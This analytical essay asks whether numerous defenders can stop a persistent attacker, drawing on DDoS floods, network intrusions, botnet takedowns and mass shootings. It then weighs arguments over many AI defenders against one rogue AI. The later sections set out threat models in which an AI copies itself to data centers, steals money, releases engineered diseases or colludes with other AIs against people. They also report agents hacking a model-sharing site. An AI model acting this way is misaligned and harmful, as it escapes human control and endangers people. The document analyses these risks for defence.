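Defenders need to be in place before a flood starts. The record flood lasted 35 seconds, and no engineer received an alert about it. The defenders that mattered were servers already in place, with rules that let them drop traffic without human approval. More than 90% of the floods that Cloudflare blocked in the first half of 2026 ended within ten minutes. A few floods last long enough for people to join the defense, such as one in August 2026 that ran for almost 50 hours.

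Most of these figures come from companies that sell protection and have little reason to publicize floods they failed to stop. The outages at the game hosts help correct for this because they appear in independent uptime records.

Absorbing a flood at its target also doesn't protect the networks that carry it there, or their customers. In one October flood, 11 of the 20 networks that sent the most traffic were American internet providers, and the outgoing traffic slowed their other customers' connections. Many providers have good defenses against incoming floods but few against floods from their own customers' machines. More than 800 networks have signed up for Cloudflare's free list of attacking addresses, but the 7.3 Tbps flood alone came from 5,433 networks.

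### Intruders who work by hand

When an intruder gets into a company's network, people have to find the intruder and cut off every way back in, usually without stopping the company's work. The company can't absorb the intrusion the way Cloudflare absorbs a flood of traffic.

CrowdStrike reports that the average time criminal intruders took to move beyond their first foothold fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 29 minutes in 2025. The fastest took 27 seconds, and in one case intruders began stealing data within four minutes. MalwareTech points out that the average was already falling before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

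To see what these speeds mean for a security team, suppose that an intruder is equally likely to break out of the first machine at any moment, with an average of 29 minutes. If the team needs a time t to contain the intruder, the chance that it succeeds before the intruder spreads is e^(−t/29), with t in minutes:

| Time from entry to containment | Intruders who haven't spread yet |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 97% |
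| 10 minutes | 71% |
| 1 hour | 13% |
| 4 hours | 0.03% |

Real intruders vary more than this, so a slow response still catches some of them.

Extra analysts are valuable only once the organization has removed the delays that come after their work. Suppose analysts take 40 minutes to reach and check an alert, a manager takes two hours to approve disconnecting the machine, and technicians need another hour to do it. Doubling the number of analysts might cut the total from 220 minutes to 200, which makes almost no difference. If analysts could disconnect the machine themselves, containment would take 40 minutes and stop 25% of intruders. With twice as many analysts, containment would then take 20 minutes and stop 50%.

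MalwareTech thinks the most common failure is that the software raises an alarm but the organization doesn't react in time. Some companies switch on every alert, so real ones wait behind false ones. In many companies, the analysts who see the alert have no authority over repairs. They may wipe the machine that raised the alarm after the intruder has already moved on with a stolen password. Companies often hesitate to cancel the stolen password because an employee or service still uses it.

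An attack continues after it spreads to a second machine. Sophos's *Active Adversary Report* for 2025, which covers more than 400 cases, found a median of about three days between the start of an attack and the theft of data. Defenders who miss the first half hour may therefore still have time to respond if somebody is watching. Often nobody is watching, since attackers launched 83% of the ransomware in these cases outside the victim's business hours.

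The same report gives some evidence that having defenders on duty helps. In attacks without ransomware, intruders spent a median of one day in the networks of organizations that paid Sophos for monitoring, and 11.5 days in the networks of organizations that called for help later. But Sophos sells this monitoring, and organizations that buy it may be more careful in other ways.

Most small organizations have no security staff on duty. ISC2, a professional association, estimated in 2024 that about 5.5 million people worldwide worked in computer security. The United States alone has about 35 million small businesses, or roughly six for every security worker in the world.

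A dentist can't call on a large bank's analysts when an intruder is copying the practice's files. The analysts have no account on the dentist's network, don't know which machines matter, and have no legal right to touch them. A company that specializes in such emergencies could help, but it would first have to agree on a contract and learn the network while the intruder kept working. Google needed none of this to protect Krebs, because it could filter the traffic before it reached his site. Small organizations can realistically draw only on defenders already connected to their systems, such as a monitoring service or the maker of their software.

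### Captured machines and their controllers

Defenders can make a botnet's millions of captured machines much less dangerous by cutting off the controller, without cleaning any of them.

The first large test was Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008 and infected millions of Windows machines. Every day, each copy used the date to calculate a list of 250 domain names and tried to contact them for instructions. The attackers needed to register only one of these names to send instructions, but researchers who analyzed the worm's code could calculate the lists in advance. From February 2009, the Conficker Working Group, an alliance of security companies, researchers and organizations that manage domain names, registered or blocked the names before the attackers could use them.

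The attackers responded with a version that, from 1 April 2009, produced 50,000 names a day under more than a hundred endings, most of them national ones such as Britain's .uk. The group then needed the managers of all those endings to cooperate, and it largely succeeded. Missing a few names would not have ruined the group's effort, because each copy tried only 500 of them a day. The attackers would have reached about 1% of the machines in a day through one missed name, and about 26% in a month if the group had missed one name every day.

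However, the attackers had another route, because copies of the new version of Conficker could pass files directly to one another. In April they used it to install spam software and a fake antivirus program on some machines. *Lessons Learned*, the Working Group's review, lists keeping the attackers from controlling the botnet as the group's greatest success and failing to clean up infected machines as its greatest failure.

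In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015), Hadi Asghari and colleagues found that nearly a million machines still carried Conficker six years later, although its creators had abandoned it. Several countries had set up national centers to help people clean their computers, but these had no visible effect on how quickly Conficker disappeared. This is evidence against the idea that more defenders will complete the cleanup, at least when the machines' owners have no reason to hurry.

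Emotet, a botnet that spread through email, was a harder target because its operators were still active and sold access to other criminals. It stole messages from each victim's inbox and replied to them with infected attachments, so the next victims thought the emails came from someone they knew. It still needed people to open the attachments. American investigators counted about 1.6 million infected machines between April 2020 and January 2021.

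Police from eight countries spent about two years mapping Emotet's servers and took control of them in January 2021. They then used the botnet's update system to direct infected machines to servers run by the police. In April, an update from the German police removed Emotet from those machines. Lack of access to infected machines had defeated the Conficker Working Group, but the police could use the system Emotet's operators had already built to reach every machine.

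The police action gave defenders ten months without Emotet, but the botnet returned in November 2021. Its operators rebuilt it by installing a new version on machines that another botnet, TrickBot, had already captured. By March 2022, researchers at the network company Lumen had counted about 130,000 infected machines, about 8% of the earlier total, although the two counts cover different periods. The police had taken the servers and the captured machines, but enough of the people, code and criminal contacts remained to start again.

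In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities took down the servers used to control Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, with help from more than 20 companies and other organizations. The four botnets had captured more than three million devices, according to the U.S. Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026).

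Cloudflare's counts of floods above 1 Tbps make it hard to judge the effect:

| Quarter of 2026 | Floods above 1 Tbps |
|---|---|
| January to March | 130 |
| April to June | 805 |
| July to September | 251 |

Cloudflare (2026) suggests in its third-quarter report that the fall to 251 may reflect the police action. But after police acted on 19 March, the number of floods rose sixfold before it fell. Other botnets may have taken over the attacks, or the decline may have had another cause, such as a separate operation in 21 countries against services that rent out DDoS attacks.

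There are good reasons to suspect the other botnets. In August 2025, American authorities dismantled Rapper Bot, a competitor of Aisuru, and its rivals quickly divided up the devices it had controlled. An engineer at Netscout told KrebsOnSecurity that another botnet usually takes over a cleaned device within minutes of it going back online. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) adds that when a security company published the flaw Kimwolf used to spread, this slowed Kimwolf somewhat, but several other botnets copied its method. Removing one controller brings lasting relief only if somebody also fixes the devices or nobody else is willing to take over.

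### Armed attacks on crowds

A gunman in a crowd is a clear example of an attacker outnumbered by defenders. He has to keep shooting to do more harm, and hundreds of people may be close enough to reach him.

The FBI's *A Study of Active Shooter Incidents in the United States Between 2000 and 2013* (Blair and Schweit, 2014) provides the fullest official figures on how such attacks unfold. It covers 160 incidents, in which attackers killed 486 people and wounded 557. The researchers could establish the duration of 63 incidents. Of these, 44 ended within five minutes, including 23 within two.

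About two thirds of the 160 incidents were over before police arrived and could confront the attacker. In 90 incidents, the attacker ended the attack himself by ceasing fire, fleeing or killing himself. Police exchanged fire with the attacker in 45. Unarmed people restrained him in 21, and armed civilians or guards exchanged fire with him in five. The Crime Prevention Research Center, which argues for wider gun carrying, says that FBI figures leave out many cases in which armed civilians stopped an attacker. Even so, people at the scene often did not or could not use their greater numbers to stop the attacker.

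In October 2017, a man opened fire on a crowd of about 22,000 people at a Las Vegas music festival from the 32nd floor of a hotel across the street. Nobody in the crowd could reach him. He fired more than a thousand rounds in about ten minutes and killed 58 people, and two more died of their wounds years later. Police entered his room about an hour after the shooting had stopped and found him dead.

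At Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in 2012, the first police officer arrived less than four minutes after the first emergency call, according to the state's attorney's report. The gunman killed himself about a minute later, after fatally shooting 26 people at the school. Sending more officers could have saved lives only if some of them had been closer.

Police numbers failed for a different reason at a school in Uvalde, Texas, in 2022. A committee of the Texas House of Representatives counted 376 officers at the scene. They took more than an hour to enter the classroom where the gunman was, because nobody took effective command and many officers treated him as barricaded and no longer attacking anyone. He killed 21 people. The committee concluded that he had almost certainly fired more than 100 of his roughly 142 rounds before any officer entered the building, but that faster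 rescue might have saved some of the wounded. The officers would also have had to go through the same doorway, where a large force benefits least from its numbers under Lanchester's linear law.

People at the scene have resisted more effectively when they understood the danger and had time to agree on a plan. On 11 September 2001, 33 passengers and seven crew members on United Airlines Flight 93 faced four hijackers. They learned by phone that other hijackers had flown planes into buildings, and they fought back about half an hour after the hijacking began. The plane crashed in a field before reaching Washington, killing everyone aboard. Passengers on the other three planes also outnumbered their hijackers, but most had less information, and many probably expected an ordinary hijacking, which people usually survived by staying calm.

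The FBI's data on American shootings are the best evidence here about crowds, and they suggest that most people present never become defenders in any useful sense. American shootings may not be typical of armed attacks elsewhere, though, and the duration figures leave out 97 incidents whose length the researchers could not establish.

### Outnumbered in fact or only on paper

The models suggested that defenders count only if they notice the attack in time, can reach it, have permission to act, and can act together. The records differ most in which of these conditions failed:

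| Attack | Noticing in time | Reaching it | Being allowed to act | Acting together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood against a large protection network | Within seconds | The flood comes to the defenders | Rules set beforehand | Hundreds of data centers at once |
| Flood against a small host | Within seconds | Only its own provider's capacity | Yes, but the provider may withdraw | Only with outside help |
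| Hands-on intrusion | Often, if anyone is on duty | Only people with access | Often after hours of delay | Difficult across departments |
| Botnet controller | Months or years available | Through domains and servers | After agreements or court orders | Dozens of organizations |
| Shooting | At once, but often without understanding it | Only people close by | Bystanders yes, police may wait for orders | Rarely in time |

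Cloudflare effectively outnumbered the operators of Aisuru because most of its advantage was already in place when the flood arrived. The Conficker Working Group and the police who took down Emotet also outnumbered their opponents. They started late and needed months to organize, but the controllers had to keep operating, so they were still there when the defenders were ready.

The game hosts, the small businesses without security staff and the crowd in Las Vegas all outnumbered their attackers, but their numbers did not help them in practice. The same was true of many companies that had plenty of analysts but a slow approval process. At Uvalde, the attack lasted long enough for hundreds of defenders to arrive, but they still failed to act, so extra time is not always enough.

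These records weaken the claim that defenders can overwhelm any attacker who has to keep working. A flood that lasts 35 seconds and a shooting that lasts two minutes both need continuing effort, but they end before most defenders can respond. For defenders not already in place, such attacks are close to one-shot attacks. Defenders gain the most from their numbers when an attacker needs days or months to get what he wants, as most botnet operators and many intruders do.

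## Arguments about many AI defenders and one rogue

A rogue AI could use any of the attacks described so far. It might move through a company's network as a human intruder would, copy itself from machine to machine, or help somebody release a disease. People who argue about whether many good AIs could stop one bad one often have only one kind of attack in mind and don't say which.

### Police, spam filters and air filters

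LeCun expects good AIs to take down bad ones, and in an early 2024 TIME interview he compared the good ones to police and armies. The interviewer asked what would happen if attacking were easier than defending. LeCun cited a RAND Corporation study which found that the models of the time didn't help people make biological weapons. He added that sharing more capable models openly would keep well-meaning people ahead of criminals. His answer covers the preparation phase, but not what the good AIs would do after someone had released a disease.

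LeCun's most detailed example, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024), is a hostile government that builds an AI to talk every American into voting for its preferred candidate. He expects each person's own AI assistant to read the messages first and treat them as spam. This attack needs continuing effort, and it favors defenders unusually strongly because every target already has an assistant that is allowed to block the messages before they do any harm. If the assistants stop 99% of messages, the attacker has to send a hundred times as many to reach the same number of people.

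LeCun's more recent remarks are mostly about prevention. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, asked him about incidents such as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes. If he is right, a leading company failed to take a fairly basic precaution, which is a poor sign for any plan that relies on everyone taking such precautions.

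In June 2026 he told a United Nations meeting that the dangers of AI-assisted hacking and bioweapons were "very widely overstated", according to the transcript in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026). In the same speech, he said that language models can invent new things only in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. But that exception covers hacking, because hacking is largely coding and an attacker can usually tell whether a break-in has worked.

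Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a more detailed case in *My response to AI 2027*. *AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others. In its worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 has goals its makers never intended. It releases a dozen diseases that infect almost everyone without causing symptoms, then triggers them with a chemical spray, killing most people within hours. Drones hunt down the survivors.

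That plan combines all three classes of attack. The diseases are self-spreading, the spray is close to a one-shot attack, and the drones need continuing effort. Defenders have their best chance while the diseases are spreading silently, since one detection could expose the plan before anyone has died. Buterin suggests equipment that continuously reads the genetic sequences of viruses in the environment to detect ones nobody has seen before.

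He also estimates the effect of other measures against an airborne disease. Cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, telling people immediately when they are infected might cut it by a factor of 3, and modestly boosting the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. The product is 18. Buterin puts the total reduction at a factor of perhaps 10 to 20, which he thinks would stop even measles.

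That is true only near the top of his range. By the usual estimates, one person with measles infects 12 to 18 others if nobody is immune. Dividing by 18 brings the reproduction number to one or below, but dividing by ten leaves it between 1.2 and 1.8. Multiplying the three factors also assumes that each measure works equally well on the infections the others miss.

Buterin thinks imperfect defenses could deter an AI that already holds a powerful position, because it would have a lot to lose and a high chance that its attack would at least partly fail. This AI differs from the actors in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual, whom no threat deters.

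Buterin expects AI to find nearly all the dangerous flaws in critical software before developers release it. To protect people from persuasion, he would give them an AI loyal to them and only slightly weaker than the persuader. He admits that all this would fail if Consensus-1 controlled every police force, could hack every country's defenses at once, or had convinced everyone that defenses are unnecessary.

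### Does the balance ever change?

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok offers a historical reason for optimism. The share of the world's population that dies in war each year has varied enormously since 1400 but shows almost no long-run trend, even though weapons advanced from swords to nuclear bombs. Computing has become millions of times cheaper since the 1970s, yet hackers haven't taken over the internet. He suggests that the balance between attack and defense stays stable because every attacker also has to defend. A country that invents a better way to invade must soon protect itself against the same method.

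*Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, a reply to Tabarrok, points out that war deaths don't measure the balance. Defense was strong in the First World War, but the long stalemate still killed millions. A brief advantage may also be enough for an attacker. Many societies lost everything to a stronger neighbor whose advantage later disappeared.

The reply's best argument about Tabarrok's explanation is that an AI might not need any defense against its own weapons. If it made the air unbreathable, people would need sealed buildings to survive, while the AI could carry on as before. This assumes that the AI no longer needs people to run power plants and repair its machines, since otherwise killing them would eventually shut it down too.

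Tabarrok's evidence is also limited because people adjust to danger. Banks put accounts online because they could mostly protect them. If hacking had been much easier, banks would have put fewer accounts online, and losses might have looked just as stable.

A more basic objection is that there is no single offense-defense balance to measure, because the balance depends on who is attacking whom, with what, and for what purpose. For example, a wall that stops tanks won't stop a virus. Protection in one conflict can even make another more dangerous. A country that has vaccinated its own people against a disease has less reason to fear releasing it.

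Most wars depend on continuing effort, so it is risky to use averages over past conflicts to predict the harm from attacks that spread on their own. Even a perfectly stable record of war deaths would be weak evidence about engineered diseases or self-copying AI.

### Why one success might be enough

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that attackers have the advantage in biology and against critical infrastructure such as power grids. A biological agent multiplies while scientists are still working on a treatment, and many viruses still have no cure. An attacker on infrastructure needs only one overlooked flaw, and the software often goes unpatched for years because the system can't be shut down or the company that wrote the software no longer exists.

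They do not say that attack is always easier. They note that software with frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, holds up better. A web browser may therefore withstand an AI attacker that would succeed against a water treatment plant. They would also let technologies that favor defense spread freely, so their disagreement with LeCun is narrower than it looks, at least for computers.

Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about a single AI that somebody releases with instructions to survive and spread. It could copy itself to scattered data centers, steal money to buy more computing power, and eventually use hacked robots to release several diseases. They think there may be no way to regain control once such an AI is released. But the early steps look more like a criminal botnet than an epidemic. Most of the steps also take time and leave traces, so defenders who knew what to look for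 would have many chances to interrupt them.

The single-domain argument applies the attacker's advantage of needing only one success to whole fields. If an attacker can take over the world by winning in one field, such as biology, strong defenses in every other field won't prevent a takeover. If there are five such fields and defenders have an independent 95% chance of holding each, they hold all five only 77% of the time. Defenders can improve their odds by adding layers of defense within a field, but their overall odds fall with each additional field in which they could lose everything.

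The argument is valid, but its importance depends on which fields are ones where success alone would let an attacker win. A disease that killed nearly everyone would be enough. Hacking probably wouldn't be, unless it also gave the attacker weapons or control of something people can't live without. The argument therefore supports strengthening defenses in the weakest of the few fields that could be decisive, but it is not a good reason to give up on defense in general.

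In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) reposts Buterin's essay with his own replies. He agrees that careful preparation could defeat any particular method of attack, including bioweapons, but says that isn't enough to win. In his example, France might protect its power grid perfectly from hackers and still lose to an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies.

They also differ on what defenders should work on. Buterin would rather "armor the sheep" than "hunt down all the wolves", partly because a powerful AI could take over a worldwide surveillance system and turn it against people. Kokotajlo shares this preference but thinks armor sometimes isn't an option. Societies, for example, deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armor wouldn't be feasible. He would focus on making sure the most powerful AIs are trustworthy and worry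 less about weaker ones.

### Defenders that can be copied

The fixed-capacity model suits a health service, which can't quickly double its number of nurses, but a company can start another copy of an AI in minutes if a chip is available to run it.

Suppose a worm doubles every hour and has infected 1,000 machines, while 100 AI defenders each clean one machine an hour. The tipping point is 144 machines, so if the number of defenders is fixed, the worm is already spreading faster than they can clean. If the defenders can instead multiply tenfold each hour, after three hours there are 100,000 of them and the tipping point is about 144,000 machines. By then the worm has infected at most 8,000, which the defenders could clean in a few minutes.

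Having ten times as many defenders still delays the deadline by only 3.3 doubling times, but defenders are now cheap enough to add by the thousand, and they can be added soon enough to help.

Defenders and attackers can both copy their AI, but only until they run out of chips to run the copies. Guan and colleagues estimate that there are 15 to 20 million data-center processors. Most belong to companies that would want to stop a rogue AI. If the rogue captured 1% of them, it would have up to 200,000, and the owners would still have 99 times as many. But the owners would first have to take those processors off other work, and paying customers might object.

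Adding copies also doesn't always improve the defense, as in the simulated network where one AI defender with full access did as well as thirty.

### A million copies, one blind spot

More copies of an AI can check more places and make up for random errors, but they don't search independently. If the model can't recognize a certain flaw, a million copies will probably all miss it.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a given model is blind to a flaw, and that otherwise its many copies are certain to find it. One model then succeeds 70% of the time however many copies run. Adding different models helps much more, unless they share blind spots too:

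| Different models | If their blind spots are independent | If there is also a 10% chance that all models miss the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 63% |
| 2 | 91% | 82% |
| 4 | 99% | 89% |

The last column is probably more realistic. In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, abramdemski points out that even hundreds of AI companies would train their models with similar methods on similar data.

A shared blind spot does less harm if the rogue runs the same model as the defenders, because it will tend to miss the same flaws. It is most dangerous when the rogue is more capable than the defenders or comes from a different developer. Copies can also be vulnerable to the same attack. Experiments with worms made of text suggest that a message that tricks one defender may trick all of them. The rogue might then take control of them.

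The same problem applies to the defenders' loyalty. If five companies each have an independent 50% chance of building an AI that does what people want, the chance that at least one succeeds is 97%. If they all use the same flawed method, it is only 50%. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who also replied to Buterin's essay, fears that several untrustworthy AIs would cooperate against people and divide the gains. Tom Davidson, another researcher, asks why they wouldn't make deals with people instead, since any one of them could inform on the rest. He adds that people can back their promises with courts and contracts, while an AI that plans to break the law gives its partners less reason to trust it.

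Finnveden still thinks people probably wouldn't offer enough. Neither of them has much evidence, because nobody has observed AIs bargaining over anything like these stakes. But having many AI defenders is reassuring only if people have good reason to believe the AIs are defenders.

### Work that can't be copied

A million AIs can design a vaccine faster than one can, but the COVID-19 vaccine took only days to design, so faster design would have saved little time. Robots may eventually speed up manufacture and delivery, but they would have to be built first.

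Buterin replies that if the leading AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second-best AI should be able to install filters and sensors in buildings. Davidson makes the related point that if physical projects take years for everyone, a defender whose AI is six months behind may have time to catch up. That seems right for an attack that needs an army of robots, but much less so for a disease, which might take one laboratory to make and a whole country's factories to stop.

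Even entirely digital work often needs somebody's permission. In the United States and Britain, entering another person's computer without permission is generally a crime, even to repair it. A rogue AI can ignore such laws, run on stolen machines and pay its bills with stolen money, but a defending AI has to stay within the law or its owner may be liable.

If defenders have permission to patch only 40% of the vulnerable machines, a million extra copies of them can't patch the other 60%. Patching the 40% helps, because a worm that searches at random would then double every 100 minutes instead of every hour, but it won't stop the outbreak.

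Governments can grant permission, but they seldom do so quickly. In early 2021, hackers left hidden access programs on Microsoft email servers around the world. In April, the FBI got a Texas court's approval to delete hundreds of these programs from American servers without asking the owners. The deletion was simple, but it came about six weeks after Microsoft released a patch, and the FBI did not install the patch.

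The police comparison is therefore less comforting than LeCun intended. His interviewer at TIME objected that police have a monopoly on the legal use of force, which good AIs wouldn't have if everyone could download a powerful model. LeCun answered that many Americans own powerful weapons too. But a warrant gives police the legal authority to enter a building, and well-armed neighbors don't have that authority, however many of them there are.

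Obeying the law does let defenders work openly with internet providers, banks and chip owners, and a court order may let them shut down a data center that a rogue could only hack. Governments could also approve certain actions in advance, such as disconnecting a machine that is attacking others. But an AI that is allowed to do more without asking can also cause more damage if it makes a mistake or someone hijacks it.

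### Worms against worms

Defenders might respond to a self-spreading attack that grows faster than their response by releasing something that spreads as well. Somebody tried this in August 2003. The Blaster worm had appeared on 11 August and infected Windows machines through a flaw that Microsoft had patched in July. Welchia, also known as Nachi, appeared a week later and entered machines mainly through the same flaw. It deleted Blaster, tried to download Microsoft's patch, and restarted the machine. Its author had programmed it to remove itself in 2004.

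Welchia repaired some machines, but it sent out so many signals in search of others that it clogged networks, including Air Canada's, where it delayed check-in, and the US Navy and Marine Corps' internal network. In September, it disrupted the State Department's system for checking visa applicants. It also reached cash machines. Welchia had links to the patch for only some language versions of Windows, so it could infect machines running the other versions without fixing them.

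It also came too late to stop the outbreak, because Blaster had done most of its spreading in the first day or so. Such a delay is hard to make up. If a worm doubles every hour and defenders release a counter-worm ten hours later, the worm already has about a thousand times as many machines. A counter-worm that spreads at the same speed stays that far behind until machines start to run out. One that doubles every half hour catches up after another ten hours, when each has reached about a million machines.

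Defenders could avoid the delay by starting the counter-worm on thousands of machines at once. But if they already have access to thousands of machines, they can send an ordinary update, which doesn't need to spread by itself. A counter-worm is most useful on machines that nobody maintains. Some of those are in hospitals and factories, where an unexpected restart could hurt someone.

Markus Kern's CRclean, a 2001 counter-worm for Code Red II, had a gentler design. It waited until an infected machine attacked it, then entered and cleaned that machine. Because it didn't search for targets, it would have added little traffic and spread only to machines that already had the worm. Nobody seems to have released it. If someone had, it would still have entered machines without their owners' permission, and any mistake in its code would have spread with it.

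An AI counter-worm might cope better with unfamiliar machines, and could perhaps check whether a restart was safe. But it would also be a self-copying AI that nobody fully controls, running on other people's computers, and if it went wrong, defenders would have a second outbreak to deal with.

### Vaccines that spread

The biological equivalent is a transmissible vaccine, usually a weakened or harmless virus that spreads between individuals and makes them immune. Around 2000, Spanish researchers tested one on a small island off Menorca to protect wild rabbits against two diseases. They vaccinated about half the rabbits they caught, and roughly half the others later had antibodies too.

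Such a vaccine can be useful even if it spreads only for a limited time. If each vaccinated person passes it to an average of 0.5 others, and few of the contacts are already immune, each dose eventually immunizes about two people. Health workers would then need about half as many doses, and the vaccine virus would die out by itself. If each person passed it to an average of more than one other, a few doses could reach most of a population, but nobody could withdraw the vaccine after its release.

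The oral polio vaccine shows both the benefit and the danger. It contains a live, weakened virus that can spread from a vaccinated child to others and immunize them, and has helped prevent millions of cases of paralysis. But where many children are unvaccinated, the virus can keep circulating and regain its ability to cause paralysis. In 2020, viruses descended from the vaccine paralyzed more than 1,000 people, while wild poliovirus paralyzed 140.

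People also can't refuse a vaccine that they catch from a neighbor. A virus that is safe for most people may harm some, such as those with weak immune systems. In 2022, Filippa Lentzos and colleagues warned in *Science* that research on self-spreading viruses was weakening the norm against releasing them, and that the same knowledge could help people make weapons. Partly for these reasons, current research is mostly on wild animals.

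A government might accept all of these risks to stop a disease that would otherwise kill billions. It would still need a vaccine tested beforehand, and it is difficult to test how a virus evolves as it spreads without letting it spread. For less extreme outbreaks, ordinary vaccines and automatic updates are much safer, because defenders can stop using them if something goes wrong.

### Different attacks and different facts

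Several of these arguments are compatible because they are about different attacks:

| Who | Main attack in mind | What keeps it going |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Mass persuasion | The attacker's continuing effort |
| Buterin | Silent diseases, with hacking and persuasion | Mostly spread from victim to victim |
| Tabarrok | Wars and ordinary hacking | Mostly the attacker's continuing effort |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Engineered diseases, infrastructure attacks, self-copying AI | Mostly spread by copying |
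| Kokotajlo | A takeover backed by a robot army | Continuing effort, with more resources than the defenders have |

LeCun could be right that personal assistants will block propaganda even if Hendrycks and colleagues are right about diseases. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the rogue has governments' trust and most of the factories by the time it turns violent, so the defenders are outnumbered and the scenario isn't really a case of one rogue against many defenders.

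Buterin and Kokotajlo disagree partly about facts, mainly how far ahead the leading AI will be. Kokotajlo would feel better if several companies stayed within three months of the leader, but expects making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than that. Davidson thinks a gap of six months would be fine. AISI estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind in hacking, which is longer than Kokotajlo's three months and close to Davidson's six, although the gap could widen if AI starts to speed up its own development.

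They also disagree about whether anyone will install the defenses in time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. Buterin conceded that getting everyone to use protective AI in a short time would be very hard, and suggested starting with politicians, officials and programmers at key companies.

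Kokotajlo challenged him to write his own version of the scenario that specifies who builds each defense and when. Kokotajlo predicts that the necessary tools would arrive only after the leading AI could sabotage them. That objection would apply much less to filters, sensors and secure software if people installed them before such an AI existed.
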